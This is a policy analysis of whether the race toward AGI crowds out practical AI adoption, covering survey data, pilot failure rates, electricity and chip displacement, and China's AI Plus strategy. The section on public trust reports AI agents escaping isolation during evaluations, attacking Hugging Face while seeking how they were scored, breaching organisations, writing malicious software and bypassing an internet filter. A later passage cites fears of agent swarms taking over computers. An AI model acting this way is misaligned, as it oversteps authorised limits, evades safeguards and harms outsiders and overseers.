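| Census, as compiled by Kent Applied | US firms with employees, October 2026 | 24.6% | Most users had AI in three or fewer functions last winter |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | 69% | Nine in ten report no effect on jobs or productivity over three years |
| McKinsey, as relayed by Fullstory | People in organisations of all sizes, 2026 | Nearly 90% | 44% are scaling AI across the organisation; 37% report a gain in operating profit |
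| Goldman Sachs, as reported by The Tribune | 2,473 programme alumni, August 2026 | 86% | 18% of users have fully integrated AI into core operations |

The survey figures range from 25% to 90% because the surveys cover different people and ask different questions. They consistently show that many organisations use AI somewhere, but few have built it into their main work and even fewer can point to a result. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents scaling AI rose from 38% to 44% between 2025 and 2026, but the share reporting an effect on profit did not rise.

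The usual measure of AI use in federal agencies is the inventory of "use cases" that each agency has to publish. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, compared the inventories of 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their AI use cases rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. This growth came before the $1 subscriptions of August 2025. However, a chatbot that three people tried and a system that screens every benefit claim each count as one use case, so an inventory is a poor measure of how much work AI does for the government.

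### Where the failure figures come from

According to figures Horowitz and Kahn cite on private projects, more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results, 88% of pilots never reach production, and 40% of deployments of "agentic" AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, will be scrapped by 2027.

The 80% figure is the weakest. It appears in almost the same words in a 2024 RAND report on why AI projects fail, but RAND did not measure it. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* explains that RAND was citing other research and that RAND's own study consisted of interviews with 65 AI experts. The figure may go back to Jeremy Kahn (2022), *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, a Fortune column about an AI entrepreneur who had written a book called *Why A.I. is A Waste of Money*. If so, it predates ChatGPT. Without a known sample or a definition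 of failure, the figure can't support an argument about AI in 2025 or 2026.

The 88% has a clearer origin. SoftwareSeni's *Why 88 to 95 Percent of Enterprise AI Pilots Never Reach Production* attributes it to a survey by the research firm IDC, in which the average company started 33 pilots and put four into production, leaving 88% that did not get there. Lenovo, which sells computers and AI services, paid for the survey. The Asia-Pacific edition, Lenovo's *CIO Playbook 2025* (2025), reports 23 pilots and three launches. Companies considered 62% of the launches successful, or about two successes for every 23 pilots.

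This figure was out of date within a year. Lenovo's 2026 edition reports that 46% of pilots had progressed into production, so the failure rate fell from 88% to 54%. IDC's Ewa Zbrorowska, quoted in ITdaily's *From test to production and a love of hybrid*, describes the same jump in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and adds that companies now run fewer pilots and choose them more carefully. A change this large in one year is suspicious, and some of it may come from surveying different respondents. Zbrorowska also thinks that 10% was a respectable rate for early, non-committal tests. A company that runs 33 cheap experiments to find four good ideas hasn't necessarily wasted its money.

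But a pilot can reach production and still go unused. A Lenovo executive told Tech Edition, in *Lenovo: Why most enterprise AI pilots never make it to production*, that only half of pilots get that far and that the intended users take up only half of those. On her numbers, about a quarter of pilots end up in use.

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Among companies with over $1 billion in revenue, McKinsey found that the share scaling AI agents had risen from 27% to 40%. Both could be right, since a company can cancel some agent projects and expand others.

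Critics of the AGI race also cite an MIT finding that 95% of generative AI pilots bring no measurable return. The Stimson Center uses it as evidence that the West lags in deployment. But Jeremy Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, points out that the researchers blamed the companies' choices more than the technology.

The reasons given for these figures are more useful than the percentages. IDC blames poor data, processes and IT infrastructure. *88% of AI projects never leave the lab*, published by CIO and Leader, gives a list of causes from Lenovo that includes weak support from senior executives, data scattered across old systems, and companies pursuing "trendy" applications. The list also includes computing resources, which demand from frontier AI development could make more expensive. The other problems would be just as serious without the pursuit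 of AGI.

### Money, electricity, chips and people

Displacement is easiest to test one resource at a time.

The argument that the pursuit of AGI crowds out the use of AI is least convincing when it comes to money. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), a second article on the Goldman Sachs survey, reports that 73% of the small firms using AI paid nothing for it or less than $100 a month. The United States has roughly six million firms with employees. If every one of them spent $100 a month, the total would be about $7 billion a year, or 1% of the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Training staff and reorganising work cost far more than subscriptions, but a firm pays for those out of its own budget. Heavy borrowing by technology companies could push up interest rates for everyone, though that effect would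 be hard to separate from everything else that moves rates.

Electricity is a better example of crowding out. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in December 2024 that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. New supply arrives slowly. Power plants finished in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier. In the region run by PJM, the largest American grid operator, the price of guaranteeing enough generating capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27. PJM's independent monitor attributed most of the earlier part of that rise to data centres. For a factory that needs one megawatt at peak times, the annual cost of capacity rises from about $11,000 to $120,000.

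That factory has a legitimate complaint, and if it wanted to install robots, it now has less money for them. But the conflict is between data centres and other electricity users, and a power shortage limits an accountant's use of AI as well as AI research. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the new demand for power comes from training frontier models.

Research and serving users compete directly for chips within an AI company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving its users. Moving a tenth of the research budget to users would have increased the capacity for serving them by a quarter. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, as Clubic reported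 in *'It surprised us'*. When customers are waiting for capacity, a company that keeps chips for research holds back adoption, at least for a few months, although that research also produces the new models that attract most of its customers.

Memory chips are the clearest example of displacement. AI processors need stacked memory, which according to the manufacturer Micron takes about three times as much silicon wafer to make as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Each gigabyte made for a data centre therefore displaces about three that could have gone into laptops or office servers. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling its Crucial memory to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. An agency that wants to replace old computers before it rolls out AI will therefore pay more. As with electricity, the cause is AI data centres in general, whichever models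 they run.

AI laboratories outbid universities and the government for top researchers, who are scarce. But only a few thousand people develop the most advanced models, whereas the United States has about 1.7 million software developers. Getting AI into a hospital takes people who understand its records and routines, and companies like OpenAI recruit few of them. The government lost many of its own specialists for reasons other than competition from the laboratories. In March 2025, for example, the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house team of software experts, as part of the administration's cuts to the federal workforce.

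Officials' attention is the hardest resource to measure. On 29 September 2026, the president directed it at both AI adoption and AI terminology. The order that set up America.gov covers public-facing federal services with more than 100,000 users a year, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

The order renaming AI, signed the same day, took staff time away from useful work. Space.com obtained NASA's compliance plan and reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that it has four phases and lasts into December. NASA has to rename websites, publications and internal systems, and expects one technical update to disrupt existing software connections. The Census Bureau had to reword the survey that measures adoption. From late October it asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence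 or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share saying yes went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new wording doesn't seem to have confused respondents. The renaming clearly wasted attention, but a programme to build AGI would not have needed it.

### What adopters get from frontier spending

Frontier spending also helps adoption, because it develops abilities that ordinary offices can use the following year. New abilities are expensive at first but quickly become cheap. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best in the world six to twelve months earlier.

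Researchers disagree widely about how fast the price of a given level of AI ability falls. Andreessen Horowitz's *LLMflation* (2024) compares the prices of the cheapest models that reached a given test score at different times. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* does the same for models as good as GPT-3.5. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) and Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) each cover several benchmarks.

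| Estimate | Fall in price per year | A $1,000 task after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 times | $40 to $10 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 10 times | $10 |
| Stanford, converted to a yearly rate | About 19 times | About $3 |
| Epoch AI | 9 to 900 times, with a median of 50 | $0.40 at the median |

None of these estimates includes the models of 2026. Epoch's range is wide because the price fell much faster for some abilities than for others, and Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not continue. Even at the slowest estimated rate, a task becomes 25 times cheaper in two years, and no realistic subsidy for adoption could lower the price that much.

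Frontier research explains only part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. If frontier spending stopped tomorrow, chips would still improve and engineers would find ways to shrink existing models, so today's abilities would keep getting cheaper for a while. Adopters would miss out on abilities that nobody had yet developed, but this would matter little to some of them, such as a town council that wants to summarise planning applications and has little use for a model that can prove theorems.

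Lower prices for AI don't always mean lower bills. Reasoning models generate more text for each answer, and an agent may call a model hundreds of times for one job, so a firm can pay a tenth as much for each word and still spend more overall. The agent is presumably doing more for the firm in return, but a finance director who sees only the total may not think the extra spending is justified.

### Would adoption be easier without the race?

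Memory, electricity and computing time would become cheaper if the laboratories halved their spending on frontier research, and some very good engineers would look for other jobs. But if a model accounts for a tenth of the cost of an AI project, halving its price saves only 5% of the budget. The other 90% goes on work such as cleaning up data, connecting systems and training people.

Federal agencies would gain little from cheaper chips. The government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) says about 80% of this typically goes to running and maintaining existing systems. When the GAO asked agencies about generative AI, officials said they had trouble complying with federal policies, finding enough technical resources and money, and keeping rules on acceptable use up to date. Cheaper chips might help with the technical resources,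 but not with the rules or with records held in systems that can't exchange data.

Private firms that don't use AI rarely cite price as the reason. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on the Census survey, finds that firms with no plans to use AI most often say it is "not applicable" to their business. Not knowing what AI can do is the second most common reason, ahead of affordability and technical readiness. North Carolina is close to the national average on most measures in the survey. Some of the firms that consider AI irrelevant are probably right, since a two-person roofing company may have little use for it, but others may not have seen a good example. The survey can't distinguish between these groups. Better information would help only the second group, and the AGI race matters little to either.

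Firms also appear to adopt AI about as fast as they intend to. According to TechInformed's description of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, adoption fell short of plans: businesses expected use to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. If a shortage of chips or power had been holding firms back, adoption should have fallen short of recent plans too. This is only indirect evidence, because firms that expected shortages would have planned to adopt less.

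Software developers adopted AI early and readily, but the difficulty lies in turning more code into finished software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Somebody still has to decide what to build, test and review it, and persuade people to use it.

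Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the rest of the process limits the gains from faster coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster and the whole process only 1.3 times faster, coding must be about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The estimate is rough because it treats a rise in coding activity as a rise in speed, and uses the highest estimate of that rise, 180%. It suggests that a much better coding model would help a software company less than a better way to review code. In a survey by Fullstory, a company that sells software for analysing how people use websites, 80% of professionals in that field reported spending more time on review because of AI. A model good enough to do the reviewing would change the calculation, and developing one would take frontier research.

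There is also good evidence that people chase impressive technology. One of the five root causes of failure in RAND's interviews was that organisations cared more about using the latest technology than about solving their users' problems. According to IDC's Asia-Pacific survey, fear of missing out drove companies into AI investments over the previous 18 months. Talk of imminent AGI probably adds to that fear, but so do salespeople and competitors' press releases. To isolate the effect of AGI talk, the critics would need to compare firms that believed it with firms that didn't.

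### Public trust after the incidents of 2026

The pursuit of AGI could also hold back adoption by frightening people. The Stimson Center, which thinks wide use depends on public trust, cites a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 32% of Americans said they trusted AI.

In 2026, tests of frontier models harmed outsiders. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where ordinary companies download AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency,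 *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The companies then slowed down. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. After an agent bypassed an internet filter on 20 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and any use of its most capable models with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking.

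These decisions cost some customers access to useful abilities, particularly security teams that wanted to test their own defences. But the delay may be worthwhile for most firms. A bank or a hospital can't accept an agent that strays beyond its instructions, and Gartner cited poor risk control as one reason it expected cancellations. If the laboratories use the pause to make agents stay within limits, work that frontier research made urgent will also help adoption.

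So far the incidents have had no visible effect on how many firms use AI. The survey that ended on 12 July came just before the public learned of the Hugging Face attack. Over the next 12 weeks, use in the same group of firms rose by 3.1 points, the largest of the three gains between January and October. Most firms use AI for drafting text, and a rogue agent in a laboratory gives them little reason to stop. The incidents could still affect slower decisions, such as whether a hospital lets an agent order drugs, but a survey of whether firms use AI at all would not measure that.

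People also use AI without trusting it. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 35% of American adults said someone in their household had used AI to search for information, while only 14% trusted the information it gave. Low trust still allows wide but cautious use, but it becomes a barrier when people would have to rely on the answer.

Opposition to data centres has more immediate effects. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article hostile to the industry, cites several polls from 2026. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and Reuters/Ipsos found that three in four said AI companies do too little to prevent serious harm. Faster, Please! quotes JPMorgan's warning that the backlash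 against data centres is "becoming financially material", and predicts that companies will keep building, but more slowly and at greater cost. Adopters will pay part of that cost. Residents object to noise, land use and electricity bills regardless of what a data centre is used for, but the race for better models is a large part of the reason companies are rushing to build at this scale. The backlash is probably the strongest way the pursuit of AGI could hurt adoption, and it may get worse.

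### Which of the three claims holds up

The evidence is strongest for neglect of adoption. Firms say they don't know what AI can do for them, 77% of the small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey would welcome more training and resources, and agencies still depend on old systems. The government could address each of these problems. But the evidence that the pursuit of AGI causes the neglect is weak. The administration's plans discussed adoption at length, but money and trained staff to carry them out were scarcer, and the laboratories aren't to blame for that shortage.

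The evidence that the pursuit of AGI misdirects the use of AI is moderate for private firms and thin for government. The evidence on firms comes mostly from interviews and surveys by companies with something to sell. In government, counting use cases and renaming software are poor ways to judge whether AI is useful, but neither practice comes from judging programmes by the strength of the model.

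The pursuit of AGI is causing displacement in the market for memory chips and probably in those for electricity and computing capacity, but it hasn't been shown to reduce AI adoption as a whole. Demand from models already in use also contributes to the displacement in these markets, and falling AI prices probably help adopters more than the displacement hurts them. This could change if power and chips stay scarce for years. An early sign would be firms that now call AI irrelevant or unfamiliar in the Census survey starting to say they can't afford it.

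## Is China putting adoption ahead of AGI, and is it working?

Several critics of the AGI race cite China as a country that chose adoption instead. Drawing on a story from game theory, Graylin compares the United States to a hunter chasing a stag, superintelligence, and China to one who settles for hares by putting existing AI into manufacturing, healthcare and education. *China's AI Strategy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, draws the same contrast. If the contrast is accurate, China has already tried roughly what Horowitz and Kahn recommend, and its results should show whether a government that puts adoption first gets more of it.

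### What AI Plus asks for

China's reputation for putting adoption first rests mainly on the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, published on 26 August 2025. The text does not mention AGI. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The plans range from crop breeding and virtual teachers to help diagnosing patients.

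The initiative's best-known targets are a 70% "penetration rate" for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, smart home devices and wearables. These targets are easy to mistake for the share of firms or workers using AI. The State Council does not say what the rate is a percentage of or how to measure it.

How hard the 70% target is to meet depends on what it measures. According to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), shipments of AI phones, computers and other smart devices passed 100 million in the first half of 2026. If 70% means that seven in ten people own one, China needs nearly a billion devices, which would take about five years at that pace. If it means 70% of new phones, manufacturers can meet the target by installing an agent on most of the phones they sell,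 whether or not the owners use it. Meeting the target under either definition would not show that hospitals or factories work any better.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, while regions and ministries adapt it to local conditions. Without a common definition, they can easily outdo each other's targets, and local officials who have to report success on time have a strong incentive to choose a generous definition. Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people, promised in its December 2025 action plan to pass 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80% by 2027. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats the national target of 90% and adds a target of 250 billion yuan (about $38 billion) for the size of the city's core AI industry.

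In more practical parts of the policy, the State Council calls for public procurement of AI, sites for piloting applications, training in AI skills, and rules that tolerate failed trials. Tolerance for failure addresses the same fear of risk that Horowitz and Kahn want Washington to reduce. A separate policy for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises and for manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

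### Progress by late 2026

The most relevant official result is that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers were using AI by June 2026. The figure comes from a report by an institute under the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), summarised in 郑 (2026), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*. In December, an industry ministry official still put the figure at "over 30%". The reported size of the AI industry had not changed either. People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026) put it at more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, and the official gave the same sum in December. Officials may prefer to report round thresholds, which would hide any progress until the next one is reached.

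China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026), a newsletter, relays a much higher estimate from IDC, that AI use among Chinese industrial firms jumped from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. The planning agency was already citing this estimate in August 2025, with a third of the year left. IDC and the ministry most likely count different firms or different kinds of use, since otherwise AI use in Chinese industry would probably have fallen sharply by the following summer. Neither number is therefore a safe basis for saying that China is ahead.

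Chinese officials admit some of the same difficulties that American firms report. According to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site, China's planning agency acknowledged when AI Plus began that there was disagreement about what AI is good for, that suppliers and users were poorly matched, and that the "last mile" of putting AI to work was difficult. More than a year later, Global Times still listed fragmented applications and high deployment costs as obstacles.

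Beijing also wants, perhaps sensibly, to slow adoption where it threatens jobs. In October 2026 the State Council's office told officials to favour AI in dangerous work and where workers are scarce, and to be cautious about how widely and quickly it spreads in labour-intensive industries. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業，減緩AI應用就業替代影響* (2026) reports that the guidance also encourages companies to warn affected workers and help them move to other jobs.

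Sceptics reply that setting targets doesn't guarantee results, and that adoption driven by subsidies can be shallow. A state-owned company that buys an AI system to meet a target has little reason to reorganise its work around the system, which is where Narayanan expects most of the gains to come from. The official figures do little to rebut this objection, because they cover users, devices, robots and investment deals rather than gains in productivity or profit. American surveys do include questions about profit, though the results are disappointing.

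### What Chinese leaders think of AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China is not racing towards AGI. They said that most of China's influential policy advisers considered today's methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, they wrote, and there was no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project.

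Official statements from that period fit their account. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI whose message, according to AEI, was to keep development "application-oriented". AEI also quotes the newsletter ChinaTalk, which reported that most delegates to the 2024 session of China's parliament saw AGI as a distant goal, detached from the country's economic reality. But some delegates had called for an AGI moonshot a year earlier, so opinion can change quickly. All of this evidence also predates the strongest models of 2026.

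In 2026 the Chinese government talked more about frontier research, though use remained central. In February, Premier Li Qiang called for large-scale commercial use and for planning for new technical approaches, according to ECNS's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). In June, a State Council meeting that he chaired called for faster construction of very large computing clusters and support for companies' "frontier exploration", etnet reported. By December the industry ministry was planning for brain-inspired AI and world models, which LeCun thinks language models lack, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. An official who expected no AGI for 30 years could support all of these measures, but they would also help a company that wanted to build it.

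Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers talk less about AGI as a turning point in history than American ones, but names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions. Their companies make two of China's most influential families of models. The United States also leaves the pursuit of AGI mostly to private companies, so China's lack of a national AGI programme distinguishes the two countries less sharply than critics suggest.

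In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry used the plainer name "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned subjects including uncontrollable agents, weapons that reach terrorists, and how to test advanced models before release. These are worries about very capable AI, but an American official listed them, rather than a Chinese one.

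At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's statement doesn't show whether he expects superintelligence soon, or at all.

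A draft rule that China's commerce ministry published in October is more revealing. It would add 23 AI technologies to the ministry's list of restricted or banned exports, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*, the ministry said attackers could use these technologies against critical infrastructure, and that in the wrong hands they could endanger humanity as a whole. The draft exempts anything already public through open models or research papers. Beijing evidently now considers some AI too dangerous to export freely, but the ministry's explanation doesn't depend on AGI being near.

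### Comparing the two countries

Few measures of AI use are the same in both countries. The table uses the Census Bureau's figures for American firms and Kahl's estimates for compute.

| Measure | China | United States | How fair is the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using generative AI | Just over 50%, June 2026 | 54.6%, 2025 | Rough: whole population against working-age adults |
| Firms using AI | Over 30% of larger manufacturers, June 2026 | 24.6% of all firms with employees and 40.7% of those with 250 or more, October 2026 | Poor: different firms and questions |
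| Share of the world's industrial robot installations | 54% | Part of the other 46% | Fair, but most robots don't use general AI models |
| Share of open-model downloads over a year | 17.1% | Less than China's | Fair, but leaves out closed models |
| Share of the world's AI compute | About 10% | About 70% | Fair, though both are estimates |

China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 and more than 700 million six months later, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). China Innovation Watch compares the December rate, 42.8% of the population, with an American survey by the St. Louis Federal Reserve and concludes that China is behind. However, the Chinese rate includes small children and the very old, while the American survey covers only working-age adults. The rate among working-age Chinese is almost certainly higher than 42.8%, so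 the two countries may be close.

Americans reached a similar level of AI use without a national target. China's growth is also hard to attribute to AI Plus, because the share of people using generative AI rose by 25 percentage points in 2025 and the policy existed for only the last four months of the year. DeepSeek, which became famous in January 2025, may well have contributed more to the increase. If so, a company whose founder takes AGI seriously helped bring AI to ordinary people, and frontier work did not hold back adoption.

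Use is fairly shallow in both countries. Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions, while 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Only 10.8% used it to write code in the earlier CNNIC survey cited by China Innovation Watch. The two surveys have identical shares for answering questions and for handling images or video, down to the decimal where both include one, so the September report may have reused old answers.

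China does lead in robots, but this mostly reflects its manufacturing rather than its use of AI. A robot arm that repeats the same weld all day doesn't need a language model. China accounts for roughly 30% of the world's manufacturing output, so it would install a lot of robots even if its factories were no more automated than anyone else's. But it accounts for 54% of robot installations, which means it installs between two and three times as many robots per dollar of output as the rest of the world. The kinds of goods it makes, such as cars and electronics, could explain much of that difference.

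Humanoid robots are closer to what people mean by AI adoption. CNNIC's institute counted more than 400 Chinese humanoid models in the first half of 2026 and expected production to pass 100,000 robots for the year. Production shows that factories can build the robots cheaply, but not that buyers have found enough useful work for them.

China's lead is clearer in open models. People's Daily Online's *From open source to global solutions* describes a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which China's share of downloads passed America's for the first time. The total number of downloads is less certain. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reports the industry ministry's claim of more than 10 billion by July 2026. A few months earlier, Graylin had given a figure of 700 million for Alibaba's Qwen, one of the most popular model families. The two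 figures probably use different counting rules, and automated systems can download the same model many times. Download counts also measure adoption worldwide, much of it by foreigners, and exclude people who pay for closed American models.

Graylin adds that the Chinese government didn't plan this lead. Alibaba gave its models away to attract cloud customers, and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers. The Chinese success that American companies notice most is therefore weak evidence for a government adoption policy.

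The United States leads clearly in compute, spending and the best closed models. CNNIC's institute puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second) in June 2026, about 2.8 times as much as a year earlier. The world's stock of AI chips multiplies by about 3.3 each year, so China may not be catching up. Chinese AI companies raised about 250 billion yuan ($38 billion) in the first half of 2026, while the four largest American spenders planned to invest $725 billion over the whole year. These amounts aren't directly comparable, because the first is outside funding and the second is capital spending, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

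Neither country leads in every kind of consumer product. Brookings reports that several Chinese companies have released phones whose AI can independently operate apps to order food or book tickets, while Apple had no equivalent at the time. But the phones had trouble accessing major apps such as WeChat because of other companies, rather than weak models. Brookings also says that many people regard the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving cars.

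### A choice or a shortage of chips

Beijing may emphasise adoption because its leaders believe, as Ding does, that countries gain power by adopting a technology widely, or because China lacks the advanced chips to compete at the frontier. Brookings thinks both reasons apply.

A chip shortage can produce cheap, widely used AI even if nobody set out to spread it. Chinese laboratories had to get more out of each chip, so they worked on models that use only part of their network for each word, and on storing a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. These methods save compute during training and also make a model cheaper to run, sometimes on a customer's own machine.

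However, China was promoting uses for AI before the shortage. CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (2022) translates a July 2022 Chinese policy on finding "scenarios", or practical applications, for AI. The first broad American chip controls came three months later, so they can't be the origin of China's interest in adoption. The timing doesn't show that Beijing had considered a race to AGI and rejected it, though. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and few governments were thinking about such a race.

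China has also made its own chip shortage worse. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would want every good chip it could get, so Beijing seems to be preparing for a long contest. It also accepted harm to adoption, since serving 700 million users takes a great many chips.

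China's focus on adoption probably reflects both preference and necessity. China favored practical uses before the export controls, and they suit its economic plans, but shortages of chips and money probably explain much of why its companies spend so little at the frontier. The June 2026 call for very large clusters suggests that Beijing wants more frontier capacity when it can get it.

The balance between the two explanations matters for American policy. If China has mainly chosen to put adoption first, American companies are racing mostly against each other, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue, and a slowdown in the United States would be less likely to hand China the lead. If China is holding back mainly because it lacks chips, its restraint will last only as long as the shortage, and selling it advanced chips could create the rival that Washington fears. The critics' argument would also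 lose some of its force, because China, with a tenth of the world's AI compute, would be a poor guide for the United States, which has seven tenths.

CNNIC's institute says that China's first cluster of 100,000 AI chips made entirely with domestic technology is now in use. How companies use it and later clusters will be better evidence of China's priorities than speeches. If most of the new capacity goes to training much larger models while customers are still waiting for service, the chip shortage was probably holding China back from the AGI race.

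## How should expected arrival dates change what a government funds?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and that the United States had to build it first. Paul Christiano thinks it could arrive within a year, and he wants developers to stop. Both dates are early, but the two men want opposite policies because Aschenbrenner worries more about China and Christiano worries more about losing control of AI. A government has to weigh those dangers before it can use an expected date to decide what to fund.

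### Racing, preparing and slowing down

The argument for racing is that almost any spending that brings superintelligence forward is worthwhile if the first country to build it keeps its lead. Jim Mitre accepts part of this argument in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). He says a Manhattan-style project makes sense for a government that only wants to stay ahead, but that it might push China into racing too. He thinks a moratorium would lower the risk of an AI escaping human control, but that China might then get ahead and turn the technology into a weapon.

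Preparing means paying for what the country will need no matter who builds superintelligence, such as people who can test models, security against theft, and emergency plans. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the AI industry to be resilient enough to ride out an attack, which would give rivals less reason to launch one. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller adds that most of the argument holds for any very advanced AI, whether or not it counts as AGI.

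The best-known call for the ability to slow AI development is *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

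Two months later, Dario Amodei, who had signed the statement, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

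Amodei also says that the United States would keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Whether he is right depends on how fast the companies were moving before they slowed down. If the United States is seven months ahead, as Epoch AI estimated in January, and American companies then move at half China's pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. But if METR is right that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, halving that pace would only return the company to its 2024 and 2025 speed. A Chinese rival that never sped up would not gain on it, and one that depends on copying American models would also slow down.

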